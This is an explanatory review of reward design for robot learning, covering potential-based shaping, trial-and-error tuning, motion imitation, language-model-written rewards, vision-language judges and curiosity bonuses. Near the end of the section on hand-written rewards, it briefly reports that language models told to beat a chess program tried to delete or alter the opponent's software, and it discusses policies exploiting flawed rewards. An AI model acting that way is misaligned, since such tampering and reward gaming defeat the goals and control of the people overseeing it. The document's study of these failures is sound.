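The same cancellation happens along any path. Adding up the extra rewards over *T* steps, each with its discount, gives

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots + \big(\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big)$$

Each situation along the way appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Everything between the two ends disappears, like the sections of a folding telescope:

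$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the robot runs forever and Φ is bounded, the first part shrinks to zero. The total is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy's return from that starting point changes by the same amount, so whichever policy was best before is still best.

When a robot falls and ends the episode at step *T*, the sum stops with γᵀΦ(s_T) left over. If the potential is high at that moment, the robot gets a reward for ending the episode, and the reward is larger the sooner the episode ends. Setting Φ to zero at every true ending removes this term.

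*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) presents a different proof, based on the value of each action. The extra reward lowers the value of every action in situation *s* by the same amount, Φ(s), so their order doesn't change. The result also covers imperfect policies, so one that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is equally close to optimal under the original. This is useful in robotics, because robots hardly ever learn the exact best policy.

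Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about how the world responds to actions. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is also safe.) *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that the potential form remains the only safe addition even when the designer has certain kinds of knowledge about the world. Most of the terms in the last section's rewards and many curiosity bonuses do not have this form, so they can change the best policy.

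### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem compares policies after learning has finished and does not guarantee faster learning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several common algorithms, adding potential-based rewards is equivalent to using the potential as the learner's first estimate of how good each situation is. The learner therefore gets a head start if the potential is a good estimate, but otherwise has to unlearn it.

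Designers therefore try to choose a potential close to the true value function. In one of Klassen's examples, a robot on a grid moves as intended 80 percent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Each attempted step brings it about 0.8 steps closer to the goal. A sensible potential is thus minus the remaining distance divided by 0.8, but walking robots have no formula this convenient.

Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tested the idea on a simulated running humanoid with ten controlled leg joints. They started with eight reward terms, two for matching the requested speed and turning rate and six for things such as torque and falling. They then tested three posture terms, for an upright trunk, a set body height and well-aligned legs. One group of robots received the posture terms directly, which rewarded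 good posture at every time step. A second group received them in potential form, which rewarded improving posture and penalized letting it get worse. A third group trained without them. Each group had ten training runs.

On the original eight terms, the potential version learned only slightly faster and ended up only slightly better, but its results varied less from run to run. Their variance was 0.95, compared with 1.9 for the direct version and 2.0 with no posture terms. Its weights were also much easier to set, because changing their size made less difference. The robots with direct posture rewards quickly learned to maximize them, but did slightly worse on the original terms than robots with no posture reward.

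Jeon and colleagues did not use the exact formula, however. They left γ out of the added terms because training was unstable with it. With γ in place, a robot that holds a perfect posture receives a small negative reward at every step, since 0.99Φ − Φ is below zero. Leaving it out has a price, which a line of algebra makes visible:

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + (1 - \gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

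The part in square brackets is the safe form. The rest is an ordinary reward for good posture, at one percent of its full size when γ is 0.99, so the guarantee no longer holds exactly, but the effect is small.

The theorem also can't correct a mistaken task reward. If the task is to stack the bricks, turning Popov and colleagues' grasping reward into a potential would, in theory, remove the incentive to flip the brick, because the gain would cancel out over the episode. But if the task is only to lift the brick, the faulty height test is the task reward, and adding a potential would leave flipping as the best policy. The same is true of the gripper that blocked the camera.

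### Setting weights by trial and error

Even when every term measures the right thing, the weights may be wrong. They determine how much of one term is worth giving up to improve another. The Go1's speed term is 5 · exp(−|error|), and its smoothness penalty has a weight of 1.5. When the robot is exactly at the requested speed, slowing down by 0.1 metres per second lowers its speed reward by 0.48. Its total reward still rises if the slower pace reduces the change in its commands by more than 0.32. Doubling the smoothness weight halves that threshold to 0.16, which makes it worthwhile to give up more speed for smoother commands.

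The rate also depends on how well the robot is already doing. If it is 1 metre per second too slow, slowing by another 0.1 lowers the reward by only 0.18, so a much smaller gain in smoothness makes up for it. A weight that works well for a trained robot may therefore encourage one that has just started training to stand still.

To balance the reward terms, designers train a policy, watch it, change a weight and train again. Jeon and colleagues adjusted the weights of their eight basic terms until the humanoid ran reasonably well, then fixed those weights and tuned the posture terms the same way. Designers can also impose some hardware limits as constraints instead of reward terms, which leaves fewer weights to adjust.

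Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92 percent had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. They then tested whether this method produces good rewards.

The test was a small computer game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, that it spends not hungry. It becomes hungry again whenever it stops eating, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty, and then it has to go back to the water. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

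Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 sets of four reward numbers and ranked the sets by the true score. They then repeated this with other discount factors and learning rates, and the rankings had almost nothing in common. When they changed the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.8, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One set produced about 94,000 steps without hunger over the whole of training at γ = 0.8, but only about 13,000 at γ = 0.99.

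They also compared four learning algorithms using 107 rewards that people had written. These rewards are closer to practice than the 5,196 made by mechanically combining nine preset values. Agreement between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Only one pair shared a best reward, which was the true score with no shaping.

### How experts do it

The human part of the study had 30 participants from four American research universities. Most were doctoral students, and all had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Those whose agents finished in the top ten earned a $10 bonus.

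All the available algorithms could learn from the true score alone, so no participant needed to shape the reward. Even so, 97 percent of the participants did, and on average they tried about four different rewards. Booth and colleagues then looked for overfitted rewards, meaning rewards that worked with the participant's own algorithm or settings but not with others. They retrained agents with every reward a participant had tried, using three standard algorithms, and counted the final choice as overfitted if an abandoned reward clearly beat it with at least one algorithm. By this measure, 15 of the 22 participants who could be judged, or 68 percent, had chosen an overfitted reward.

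The threshold for a clear win was fairly low, at 20,000 extra steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, or an average of four steps per 200-step episode. A stricter threshold would presumably give a figure below 68 percent. Some losses far exceeded this threshold, though. One participant tried a reward that yielded 138,092 steps without hunger under one of the standard algorithms, then submitted one that yielded 1,031.

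Overfitting a reward to one algorithm makes comparisons between algorithms hard to interpret. PPO did worse than the algorithms that Seo and colleagues chose, and SAC did worse than Dreamer in Wu and colleagues' experiment. If the designers developed those rewards while watching the algorithm that did better, part of its lead may come from the reward. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, a fixed one that states the task and is used to judge results, and an adjustable one that helps the algorithm learn.

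A more serious problem was that many rewards described the wrong task, even though the game was very simple. Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy for each participant's reward and checked whether it did as well as the best policy for the true score. 83 percent of the rewards passed when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47 percent still passed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

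Their comments suggest a reason. Most people (83 percent) had rated how good each situation was and used the ratings as rewards. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. This ranking seems sensible, but the learner adds up the rewards over time. The best policy is therefore to stay at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 at every step with no risk of thirst. On the longest walk to the food on the smaller grid, which takes nine steps, the agent has only a 39 percent chance of arriving before it gets thirsty again.

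Like the bicycle reward 25 years earlier, this reward function mistakenly rewards the agent repeatedly for something that should only be a step towards the goal. A potential-based reward would have rewarded the agent once for quenching its thirst and penalized it when the thirst returned. Only 30 percent of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate.

The study is limited as evidence about robots because it covers a single game, the participants had an hour, and few of them were senior researchers. Robot designers have more time and can watch the robot move, which makes some mistakes obvious. But they also have to choose many more than four numbers.

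### The case for writing rewards by hand

The best defence of hand-written rewards is that people can find and fix mistakes in them. Jeon and colleagues' whole reward fits in a short table of terms and weights, where an engineer can see that the penalty for a fall is 100 and that the requested speed has twice the weight of the requested turning rate. A reward learned by a neural network has no such table to check.

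Failures also tend to appear in simulation, where they do no damage. Without the posture terms, Jeon and colleagues' humanoid ran with its legs turned inwards. This barely affected the average score, but anyone watching could see it. They think the stance gave the robot sideways stability early in training, when it was still falling, and then persisted even though it made fast turns worse. One of the posture terms keeps the legs pointing forwards, and both the direct and the potential version of the terms fixed the problem. An exact potential cannot change which policy is best, so the inward stance was probably suboptimal and training had failed to correct it. The potential version dropped γ, though, which left a small direct reward that may also have helped.

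Designers can fix a faulty reward quickly because training is fast. Each of Jeon and colleagues' runs took about 30 minutes on one graphics card, so a designer could try about 16 versions in a working day. The rewards in the bicycle, brick and violent humanoid examples were also early versions, which their designers later fixed.

Sometimes the best way to fix faulty partial rewards is to remove them. Popov and colleagues removed all of theirs by starting each attempt at a random point along a successful one. The arm often began with the brick nearly in place, so the reward for a finished stack was enough. Training took the equivalent of less than an hour on 16 simulated robots, but an earlier policy or a person had to provide the successful attempts.

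This defence depends on somebody seeing the failure in time. A reward can pass every test and still fail in a situation nobody tried, such as the opposite corner in Hungry Thirsty or, for Huang and colleagues' humanoid without its style terms, a position against a wall. Reading the reward helps less here, because each term may look reasonable even when their sum causes the failure, and behaviour is hard to predict from a table of nineteen weights.

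Simulation can also hide failures. Fu and colleagues' quadruped, for example, took rapid little steps that were harmless in simulation but could damage real motors. A robot that learns on its own hardware, like Wu and colleagues' A1, risks damage whenever it fails, and every new version of its reward adds another hour of wear.

Improving the learner can break a reward that used to work. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports capability thresholds beyond which an agent's behaviour suddenly changes and its score on the true goal drops sharply, because it can now exploit a flaw in the written reward. Tests on a weaker agent would give little warning. This has since become a practical problem outside robotics. In 2025, some language models told to beat a stronger chess program tried to delete or alter their opponent's software. A walking policy that only sets joint angles cannot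 do this, but engineers who keep an old reward and train a larger network on it for longer still need to test the robot again, as does anyone who lets a program write the reward.

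## Can demonstrations or language models replace the hand-written reward?

Engineers have tried to replace hand-written reward formulas with recordings of people and animals, language models that write the formula as program code, and neural networks that score videos of the robot. All three can save work, but each still depends on something a person has to write or check.

### Copying a recorded movement

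It is hard to write a formula for a good cartwheel, but easy to record one. Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, trained simulated characters to copy short clips, most of them motion capture of people. At every time step, the program looks up the pose in the clip at that moment and rewards the character for matching it:

$$r_{\text{imitation}} = 0.65\,r_{\text{pose}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{velocity}} + 0.15\,r_{\text{hands and feet}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{centre of mass}}$$

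Each term is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows. The term for the hands and feet is exp(−40 Σd²), where d is the distance in metres of each hand or foot from its place in the clip. It drops to 0.67 if one foot is 10 centimetres off, and to 0.20 if both hands and both feet are. A humanoid trained with this reward learned 24 skills, including a backflip and a headspin. The designer has to find a clip of each skill instead of inventing reward terms for it.

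The clip can also supply starting poses for training. Peng and colleagues started each episode at a random moment in the clip, often in mid-air, much as Popov and colleagues started their arm partway through a successful stack. A character that starts every backflip from standing has to learn the take-off before it can practise the landing, and until it can land, jumping earns less reward than staying on the ground. Peng and colleagues also normally ended an episode when the torso or head touched the ground. With a fixed starting pose and episodes of fixed length, training on the most acrobatic clips often failed.

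A clip shows how to move, but not where to go or what to hit, so Peng and colleagues added a hand-written task reward. To steer a walking character, they used exp(−2.5 · max(0, v* − v)²), where v* is the target speed in the chosen direction and v is the character's actual speed in that direction. The character loses reward for going too slowly but not for going too fast.

### Learning a style from a dog

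Matching a clip step by step also fixes the timing of every movement, which is awkward for a robot that must follow changing commands. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (2022), Escontrela, Peng and colleagues instead used a method from computer animation to reward a robot for its general style of movement.

They took 4.5 seconds of motion capture of a German shepherd and fitted the movements to the body of a Unitree A1. A second neural network, the discriminator, receives two consecutive states of a body and learns to output 1 if they come from the dog and −1 if they come from the robot. If its output is D, the robot's style reward is

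$$r_{\text{style}} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - 0.25\,(D - 1)^2\right)$$

This gives 1 for movement that the discriminator classes as the dog's, 0.75 when the discriminator outputs 0, and 0 for movement it confidently classes as the robot's. The two networks train together, so the robot has to become more doglike as the discriminator gets better at finding differences. The total reward weights the style reward at 0.65 and a hand-written reward for matching the requested speed and turning rate at 0.35.

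Escontrela and colleagues compared this in simulation with a version of Rudin and colleagues' reward that had 13 hand-written style terms, and with no style reward at all. The cost of transport is the mechanical power divided by weight times speed, and the table gives its range over four speeds:

| Style reward | Speed when asked for 1.6 m/s | Cost of transport |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the dog | 1.52 | 0.93 to 1.12 |
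| 13 hand-written terms | 1.67 | 1.37 to 1.54 |
| None | 1.61 | 5.18 to 14.03 |

The policy trained without a style reward matched the requested speeds best overall. It did so by vibrating its feet against the ground so violently that Escontrela and colleagues did not try it on hardware. The policy trained on dog motion ran on a physical A1 robot and switched from a pace to a canter when the requested speed rose from 1 to 2 metres per second.

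Escontrela and colleagues think their policy saved energy because evolution has made dogs efficient. That is plausible, but the hand-written reward they compared it with had no term for mechanical power. Fu and colleagues got efficient gaits from such a term without any animal data, so a reward that included one would have been a stronger baseline. A learned style reward is also harder to check than a list of 13 terms and their weights.

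### Better recordings, shorter rewards

Tracking has since moved from animation to physical humanoids. Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, trained the Unitree G1 with four tracking terms and three penalties:

$$r = \sum_{\chi} \exp\left(-\frac{\bar e_\chi}{\sigma_\chi^2}\right) - \lambda_l\, r_{\text{limit}} - \lambda_s\, r_{\text{smooth}} - \lambda_c\, r_{\text{contact}}$$

The sum runs over errors in position, orientation, velocity and rotation speed, each averaged over selected parts of the body, and σ sets how large an error the reward tolerates. The penalties discourage the robot from pushing joints to their limits, changing commands abruptly and hitting itself. Liao and colleagues used the same settings for every motion. They divided each recording into one-second pieces and made the robot practise most where it failed most. The robot learned three long routines within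 10,000 rounds of training each this way, but without the focused practice it was still failing them after 30,000, at a cartwheel, a spinning jump and a balance.

The physical G1 performed two cartwheels in a row and a jump with a full turn. Liao and colleagues report that the robot occasionally failed when its estimate of its own position drifted, especially while getting up from the ground, but they don't say how often.

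A person's movements don't fit a robot with different proportions, so a program has to adapt them first, which is called retargeting. Careless retargeting can put the robot's hands inside a box or make its planted feet slide. Tracking then rewards the robot for something impossible, and designers have often added reward terms to compensate. *OmniRetarget* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) corrects the recordings instead. Its program links points on the body, the object and the ground in a mesh, then finds the robot pose that distorts the mesh least. The pose also has to keep the joints within their limits, the planted feet still and the body out of solid objects.

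Yang and colleagues then trained simulated robots on recordings from their program and from three others, with the same reward and settings. These are the success rates:

| Retargeting program | Moving boxes | Climbing and crawling |
|---|---|---|
| OmniRetarget | 82% | 95% |
| PHC | 71% | 53% |
| GMR | 51% | 79% |
| VideoMimic | 4% | 52% |

This is good evidence that a short reward needs clean recordings, although Yang and colleagues chose the test and its settings themselves. When the robot only had to move across open floor, policies trained on their data and policies trained on an existing Unitree dataset both succeeded every time. Clean data therefore seems to matter most when the robot has to touch things. *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (2026) also argues for quality over quantity, using about 3.5 hours of motion that remained after duplicated, infeasible and low-quality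 clips were removed.

Yang and colleagues count five reward terms, fewer than BeyondMimic's seven, partly because they count all four kinds of body tracking as one term. They keep the three penalties and add a term for tracking objects.

Yang and colleagues still did some design by hand when the robot's body differed too much from a person's. A person who flips off a wall bends the foot to grip it, but the G1's feet are rigid. The researchers removed the reward for matching the angle of the feet and doubled the position error allowed before an episode ends, from 0.25 to 0.5 metres. The physical robot then succeeded in all five attempts.

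Tracking also produces fixed routines. In one 30-second sequence, the G1 carries a chair to a platform, climbs onto it, leaps off and rolls. The policy has no input for the chair or the platform, so both must be where they were in the recording. To make movement steerable, Liao and colleagues trained another model on the tracking policies' behaviour. It predicts the next movements and adjusts them to reduce a penalty, such as the squared difference between the predicted and requested speed. A new task needs no retraining, but a designer still has to write it as a formula.

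### Language models that write the reward

When nobody has a recording, a language model can write the reward from a description. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the designer's usual cycle of trial and error:

1. The language model GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code without its reward, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. The computer trains a policy with each one.
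3. A fitness function, written by people, scores the trained policies.
4. For the best reward, a program lists how the fitness score and every reward term changed during training.
5. GPT-4 reads the list and writes 16 new versions, for example with a different weight, formula or extra term.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat for five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times, for a total of 400 candidate rewards per task. The list in step 4 helps show why a reward failed, which a single score can't do. For example, a term that never changes during training is probably not contributing to learning. On one group of tasks, giving GPT-4 only the fitness score lowered the results by 28.6 percent.

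Ma and colleagues reported in 2023 that Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83 percent of 29 simulated tasks, with an average improvement of 52 percent. The 83 percent seems to include ties, because in their detailed results Eureka matched or beat people on all nine tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other. Eureka could also try hundreds of rewards against the score used to judge it, but was compared with only one published human reward per task. The training settings favoured the human rewards, though, since people had tuned the settings to suit them. The result shows that a large automated search can beat published rewards, but not that a language model would beat an engineer given the same number of attempts.

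The fitness function is also written by hand and can leave things out. Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic statistics with feedback from a person who watched a simulated humanoid run and described what to improve. The resulting humanoid ran more slowly, but its gait looked safer and more stable, and most of the 20 people who compared the results preferred it.

Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, ran Eureka again with a newer language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a simulated Unitree Go2 quadruped, it scored 79.6 percent for trotting but 0.8 percent for cantering, a gait in which the feet land in three beats. They say this is because training statistics don't show what a gait looks like. A robot told to trot could earn a high reward by pulling itself forward with its front legs and dragging the hind ones. However, the scores come from one selected policy per task, so the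 canter result may partly reflect an unlucky search.

ROOT adds video and a fuller memory to Eureka's cycle. After each training run, a video-language model describes how the robot's movement differs from the request. The program stores this description with the reward, the policy and the statistics. Language models then compare all the earlier attempts, choose one to return to and propose a change. ROOT scored 86.8 percent for trotting and 70.5 percent for cantering. Its average across the canter and two gaits of a simulated ant was 51 percent with both video and memory, 11 percent without the memory and 2 percent with neither.

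Evidence from physical robots is more limited. Sadikoglu and colleagues compared one of ROOT's trotting policies with the manufacturer's controller and a policy trained with a hand-written reward, in seven or eight trials on a real Go2. ROOT's policy had the most regular rhythm and moved its joints less abruptly than the manufacturer's controller, but the manufacturer's controller kept the diagonal legs closer to perfect unison. None of the seven measures covered speed or falls.

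*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) avoids the risk of running a new policy on hardware by testing its generated rewards on recordings. People steered a robot through three manipulation tasks, succeeding 25 times and failing 25 times at each. When a successful attempt was paired with a failed one, the successful attempt got the higher average reward about 96.5 percent of the time. This check is useful but easier to pass than training, because a learner tries movements that no human operator would make, and those movements are the most likely to expose a flaw in the reward.

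### Judges that watch the robot

People can usually see whether a robot has completed a task such as opening a drawer, but a hand-written reward formula needs a sensor or a simulator to measure success. A learned reward model scores success from camera images and a written instruction. *RoboReward* (2026) describes such a model for real robots, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters.

The test used a six-joint WidowX arm, which had to put a toy monkey on a towel and pull out a drawer. After each attempt, the judge gave a reward, and the learning algorithm made the actions in well-rewarded attempts more likely. When a person gave the rewards instead, success rose from 5 to 75 percent for the monkey and from 10 to 90 percent for the drawer. With the learned judge, success reached 80 percent for the drawer, and the gap from the human-reward result was larger for the monkey. The judge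 did much better than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google's model for robots, in the same role. *Large Reward Models* (2026) also reports that rewards from vision-language models corrected several kinds of failure on real robots.

This removes the need to write a formula such as Popov and colleagues' faulty test of the brick's height. People still have to write the instruction, decide when an attempt ends and supply a policy that sometimes succeeds. The arm could learn from a reward at the end of each attempt only because it already succeeded in 5 to 10 percent of them.

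That low starting rate also makes the judge's mistakes important. Suppose it recognizes every success but also passes 10 percent of failures. In the first 100 attempts with the monkey, it would reward 5 successes and 9 or 10 failures. If those mistakes are random, the arm can still learn, because every success gets a reward and few failures do. But if the judge consistently passes one kind of failure, such as holding the monkey over the towel without letting go, that failure gets the same reward as success, and the arm can learn to do that instead.

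Vision-language models do make such mistakes in practice. Sadikoglu and colleagues had three of them rate finished gaits from 1 to 5, using videos from three angles and facts from the simulator. A trot produced by an older method called L2R was rated 4.61, nearly the same as ROOT's 4.67, but it scored only 9.8 percent when measured in the simulator, while ROOT's scored 86.8 percent. Another method, LAPP, was rated 3.94 for a trot that measured 0 percent and only 3.22 for a canter that measured 70.8 percent. The measurement for trotting multiplies scores for survival, speed, coordination and smoothness, so a very low value doesn't show which one was bad. Even so, a policy trained on these ratings would have gained little reward by fixing its trot.

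*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) finds that paraphrasing an instruction can also make vision-language models give contradictory rewards to the same robot movement. A designer who uses one wording throughout training will not see the contradiction, but that wording may reward the wrong behavior.

### Where designers still start by hand

Walking on command is the clearest case for a hand-written reward. Seo and colleagues used BeyondMimic's reward to teach the G1 a dance of more than two minutes, but wrote their own reward for walking. A walking robot has to handle many combinations of speed, turning, rough ground and pushes, which no single clip covers, and its speed is easy to measure in simulation. A formula also takes little computation. The Go1's 4,096 simulated copies need 204,800 rewards per second of simulated time, far too many for a large video model to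 produce.

Recovery from falls is harder to learn from recordings, because a robot can land in countless positions and a clip starts from only one. Tracking methods also usually end the episode when the robot strays too far from the clip, so it gets no practice at recovering from a bad fall. Clips of people getting up work to some extent in DeepMimic's simulations and, less reliably, on Liao and colleagues' robot. When their steerable robot fell, it mostly lay still until people picked it up. Huang and colleagues taught a humanoid to get up using hand-written reward terms and no clip.

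Robots with unusual bodies may have no person or animal to copy. Peng and colleagues used hand-made animation for a simulated *Tyrannosaurus* and a dragon, but then someone must animate the motion instead of writing a reward. Language models don't need an animation, but their results on unusual bodies are still uneven. ROOT's ant scored 48 percent for crawling like a crab and 36 percent for creeping like a spider.

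For a new task with no recordings, the best method may be to write a reward by hand and let a program improve it. Ma and colleagues gave Eureka a human-written reward as its first attempt on several tasks for robot hands. The resulting rewards beat both the human rewards and those from Eureka's usual search on every task, even where the human reward was poor. The researchers suggest that people generally know which quantities matter for a task but are worse at combining them into a reward.

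## How is curiosity turned into a reward?

The methods in the last section all give the robot some description of the job, in a recording, a program or a video model's scores. A curiosity bonus contains no such description. The argument for adding one, despite the apparent risk of distracting the robot from its work, starts from the limited time and experience that real learners have.

### Why reward something other than the goal?

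Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate two things that engineers usually treat as one. The designer has a measure of success, which they call fitness, and the learner has a reward that it tries to maximize. The optimal reward is the one that produces the highest fitness, on average, in the environments where the learner may find itself:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\left[F(h_{r,E})\right]$$

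Here $h_{r,E}$ is everything that happens when the learner trains in environment $E$ with reward $r$, and $F$ is the fitness of that history. The definition does not require the best reward to be the fitness itself. A learner with unlimited time would gain little from any other reward, but one with a short life may do better with a reward that leads it to useful experience sooner.

They tested this on an earlier version of Hungry Thirsty, the game in Booth and colleagues' study of reward design. The agent lived for 75,000 steps on a 6 × 6 grid with walls, and its fitness was again the number of steps without hunger. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards, and this was the best one:

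| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The fitness measure ignores thirst, but the best reward gives a hungry agent 0.04 less reward when it is also thirsty. Every reward that outperformed the best one that ignored thirst also penalized thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal, because an agent that gained too much from drinking did not eat often enough.

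In a second experiment, which comes closer to curiosity, two boxes stood in random corners of the grid. A closed box held food, which escaped unless the agent ate it on the step right after opening the box. In one version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000, so nothing it did in that time could raise its fitness. The best of 54,000 rewards penalized a hungry agent less when a box had just opened (−0.01) than at most other times (−0.05). The agent so learned to open boxes while they were still empty, and it could eat as soon as food appeared. With the best reward based on fitness alone, it had to start learning about boxes at step 10,000.

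This shows that a term unrelated to the designer's measure can help, but not that a general curiosity bonus will. The search produced a reward for opening boxes, which worked because every environment in the test hid its food in boxes. The search also required simulated lifetimes for tens of thousands of rewards, which nobody could run on a physical robot. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, makes the wider claim that internal rewards can improve the performance of limited agents, but only if the rewards are well designed. A designer who adds a standard curiosity bonus hasn't searched for the best reward and is assuming that novelty tends to be useful in the robot's surroundings.

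### Counting visits and predicting what comes next

The simplest bonus depends on how many times, $n(s)$, the robot has been in situation $s$:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}} \quad \text{or} \quad r_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{n(s)}$$

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) mentions both 1/√n and 1/n as the reward for the nth visit to a place. On the hundredth visit, the first gives 0.1 and the second gives 0.01. Either way, the reward for familiar places shrinks and the robot moves on.

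Counting visits requires only a table, but it works only if situations repeat. The Go1's 48 readings practically never take the same values twice. Even if a designer rounded each reading to one of ten levels, there would be 10⁴⁸ possible situations, and the robot would visit almost none of them more than once. Pseudo-counts avoid this problem by using a statistical model of which observations are common, so a new situation counts as partly visited if it resembles familiar ones. However, the designer has to build and train that model.

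A prediction-error bonus works without counting. A network learns to predict the robot's next observation from its current observation and action, and the bonus is the size of the error. The error should be larger where the robot has had less practice. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this method in 1991.

With a camera, most of the error can come from things that don't matter. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No network can predict the position of every leaf, so a robot that predicts pixels would go on earning a bonus for looking at a tree. Their network predicts a summary of the image, φ, instead:

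$$r_{\text{int}} = \frac{\eta}{2}\left\|\hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\right\|^2$$

Here $\hat\phi$ is the predicted summary and η sets the scale. The method learns what to include in the summary by training another network, the inverse model, to infer which action the robot took between two consecutive images from their summaries. Training keeps information about a wall that gets closer when the robot moves forward, because it helps identify the action, but does not push the summary to include information about the leaves, which doesn't help.

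The method requires training two extra networks alongside the policy. The summary also changes as the inverse model learns, so the same situation can earn a different bonus later in training.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments with a prediction-error bonus as their only reward. Predicting raw pixels worked badly throughout. Agents using the learned summary outscored random play in 75 percent of the Atari games, compared with 70 percent for agents using a summary from a network with fixed random weights. The learned summary also seemed to transfer better to new levels of *Super Mario Bros.* Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers tend to place new sights along the route to success, so curiosity helps agents score points, but few robot workplaces are laid out this way.

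### The noisy television

Prediction error is high in unfamiliar situations, but it is also high wherever the outcome is random. Suppose a robot has to reach a goal 200 steps away, which is worth 1 and ends the episode. Next to the robot is a screen that shows a new random image at every step. The best the network can do is predict the average image, so its error stays near 0.9 however long it trains. With γ = 0.99 and a bonus weight of β, watching for ever is worth

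$$\beta\,(0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.9 + 0.99^2 \times 0.9 + \dots) = \frac{0.9\,\beta}{1 - 0.99} = 90\,\beta$$

The goal, seen from the start, is worth

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

If we ignore any bonuses on the way to the goal, the best policy is to stay and watch the screen once β exceeds about 0.0015.

Changing the discount factor γ hardly helps. A higher γ makes the distant goal worth more, but it also makes endless watching worth more. At γ = 0.999 the limit on β falls to 0.0009, and even the best value of γ, about 0.995, raises it only to 0.002.

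Burda and colleagues built this trap in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The agent never found the goal without a bonus, but typically learned to reach it every time with one. They then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning became drastically slower, although some agents still reached the goal consistently after long training. The calculation above describes the best policy for the combined reward, which training can miss, as it did in the runs that still reached the goal.

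The inverse model doesn't solve this version of the problem. The agent's own action changes the picture, so the picture helps identify the action and stays in the summary. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, acknowledge that the 2017 method fails when the agent itself causes the noise.

An agent can fall into the same trap without a television. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game with very rare rewards from the first section, Burda and colleagues had the simulator sometimes repeat the previous action at random. An agent with a prediction-error bonus went back and forth between two rooms, because near the boundary it could not predict whether one more step would take it across. It averaged 400 points, while an agent with no bonus averaged 2,497. A legged robot's feet sometimes slip, which creates similar noise.

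### Bonuses that shrink in front of the screen

Burda and colleagues replaced the prediction of the future with a problem that always has a definite answer. In random network distillation (RND), they give a network $f$ random weights and never train it. It turns each observation $x$ into a list of numbers. A second network, $\hat f$, trains to produce the same numbers for the observations the robot has met, and the bonus is its error:

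$$r_{\text{int}} = \left\|\hat f(x) - f(x)\right\|^2$$

The second network copies the first network's outputs well only for observations similar to those in its training data, so a large error indicates something new, even though the outputs themselves are meaningless. An agent earns little bonus for walking between two rooms once both are familiar, even if what happens at the boundary is random. Computing the RND bonus takes only a single pass through a network for each batch of experience. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, RND averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player.

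RND also has weaknesses. The second network soon copies the right numbers for a screen with 20 channels, but every image of fresh static is new, so the bonus falls only as the network gets better at static in general. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to fix another flaw, an inconsistent bonus, by drawing the target numbers from a normal distribution instead of using one fixed answer.

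RND also gives little help with plans that take a long time to succeed. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has four keys and six doors, each key works once, and the last room is behind two of the doors. The agent therefore has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut, even though opening them would earn points immediately. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost points, and their agent only rarely found the right strategy by chance.

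Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta kept the prediction of the next observation but stopped comparing it with what happened. They train five networks from different random starting weights, each on its own random sample of the robot's experience, and reward the robot when the networks disagree:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\|f_k(s,a) - \bar f(s,a)\right\|^2$$

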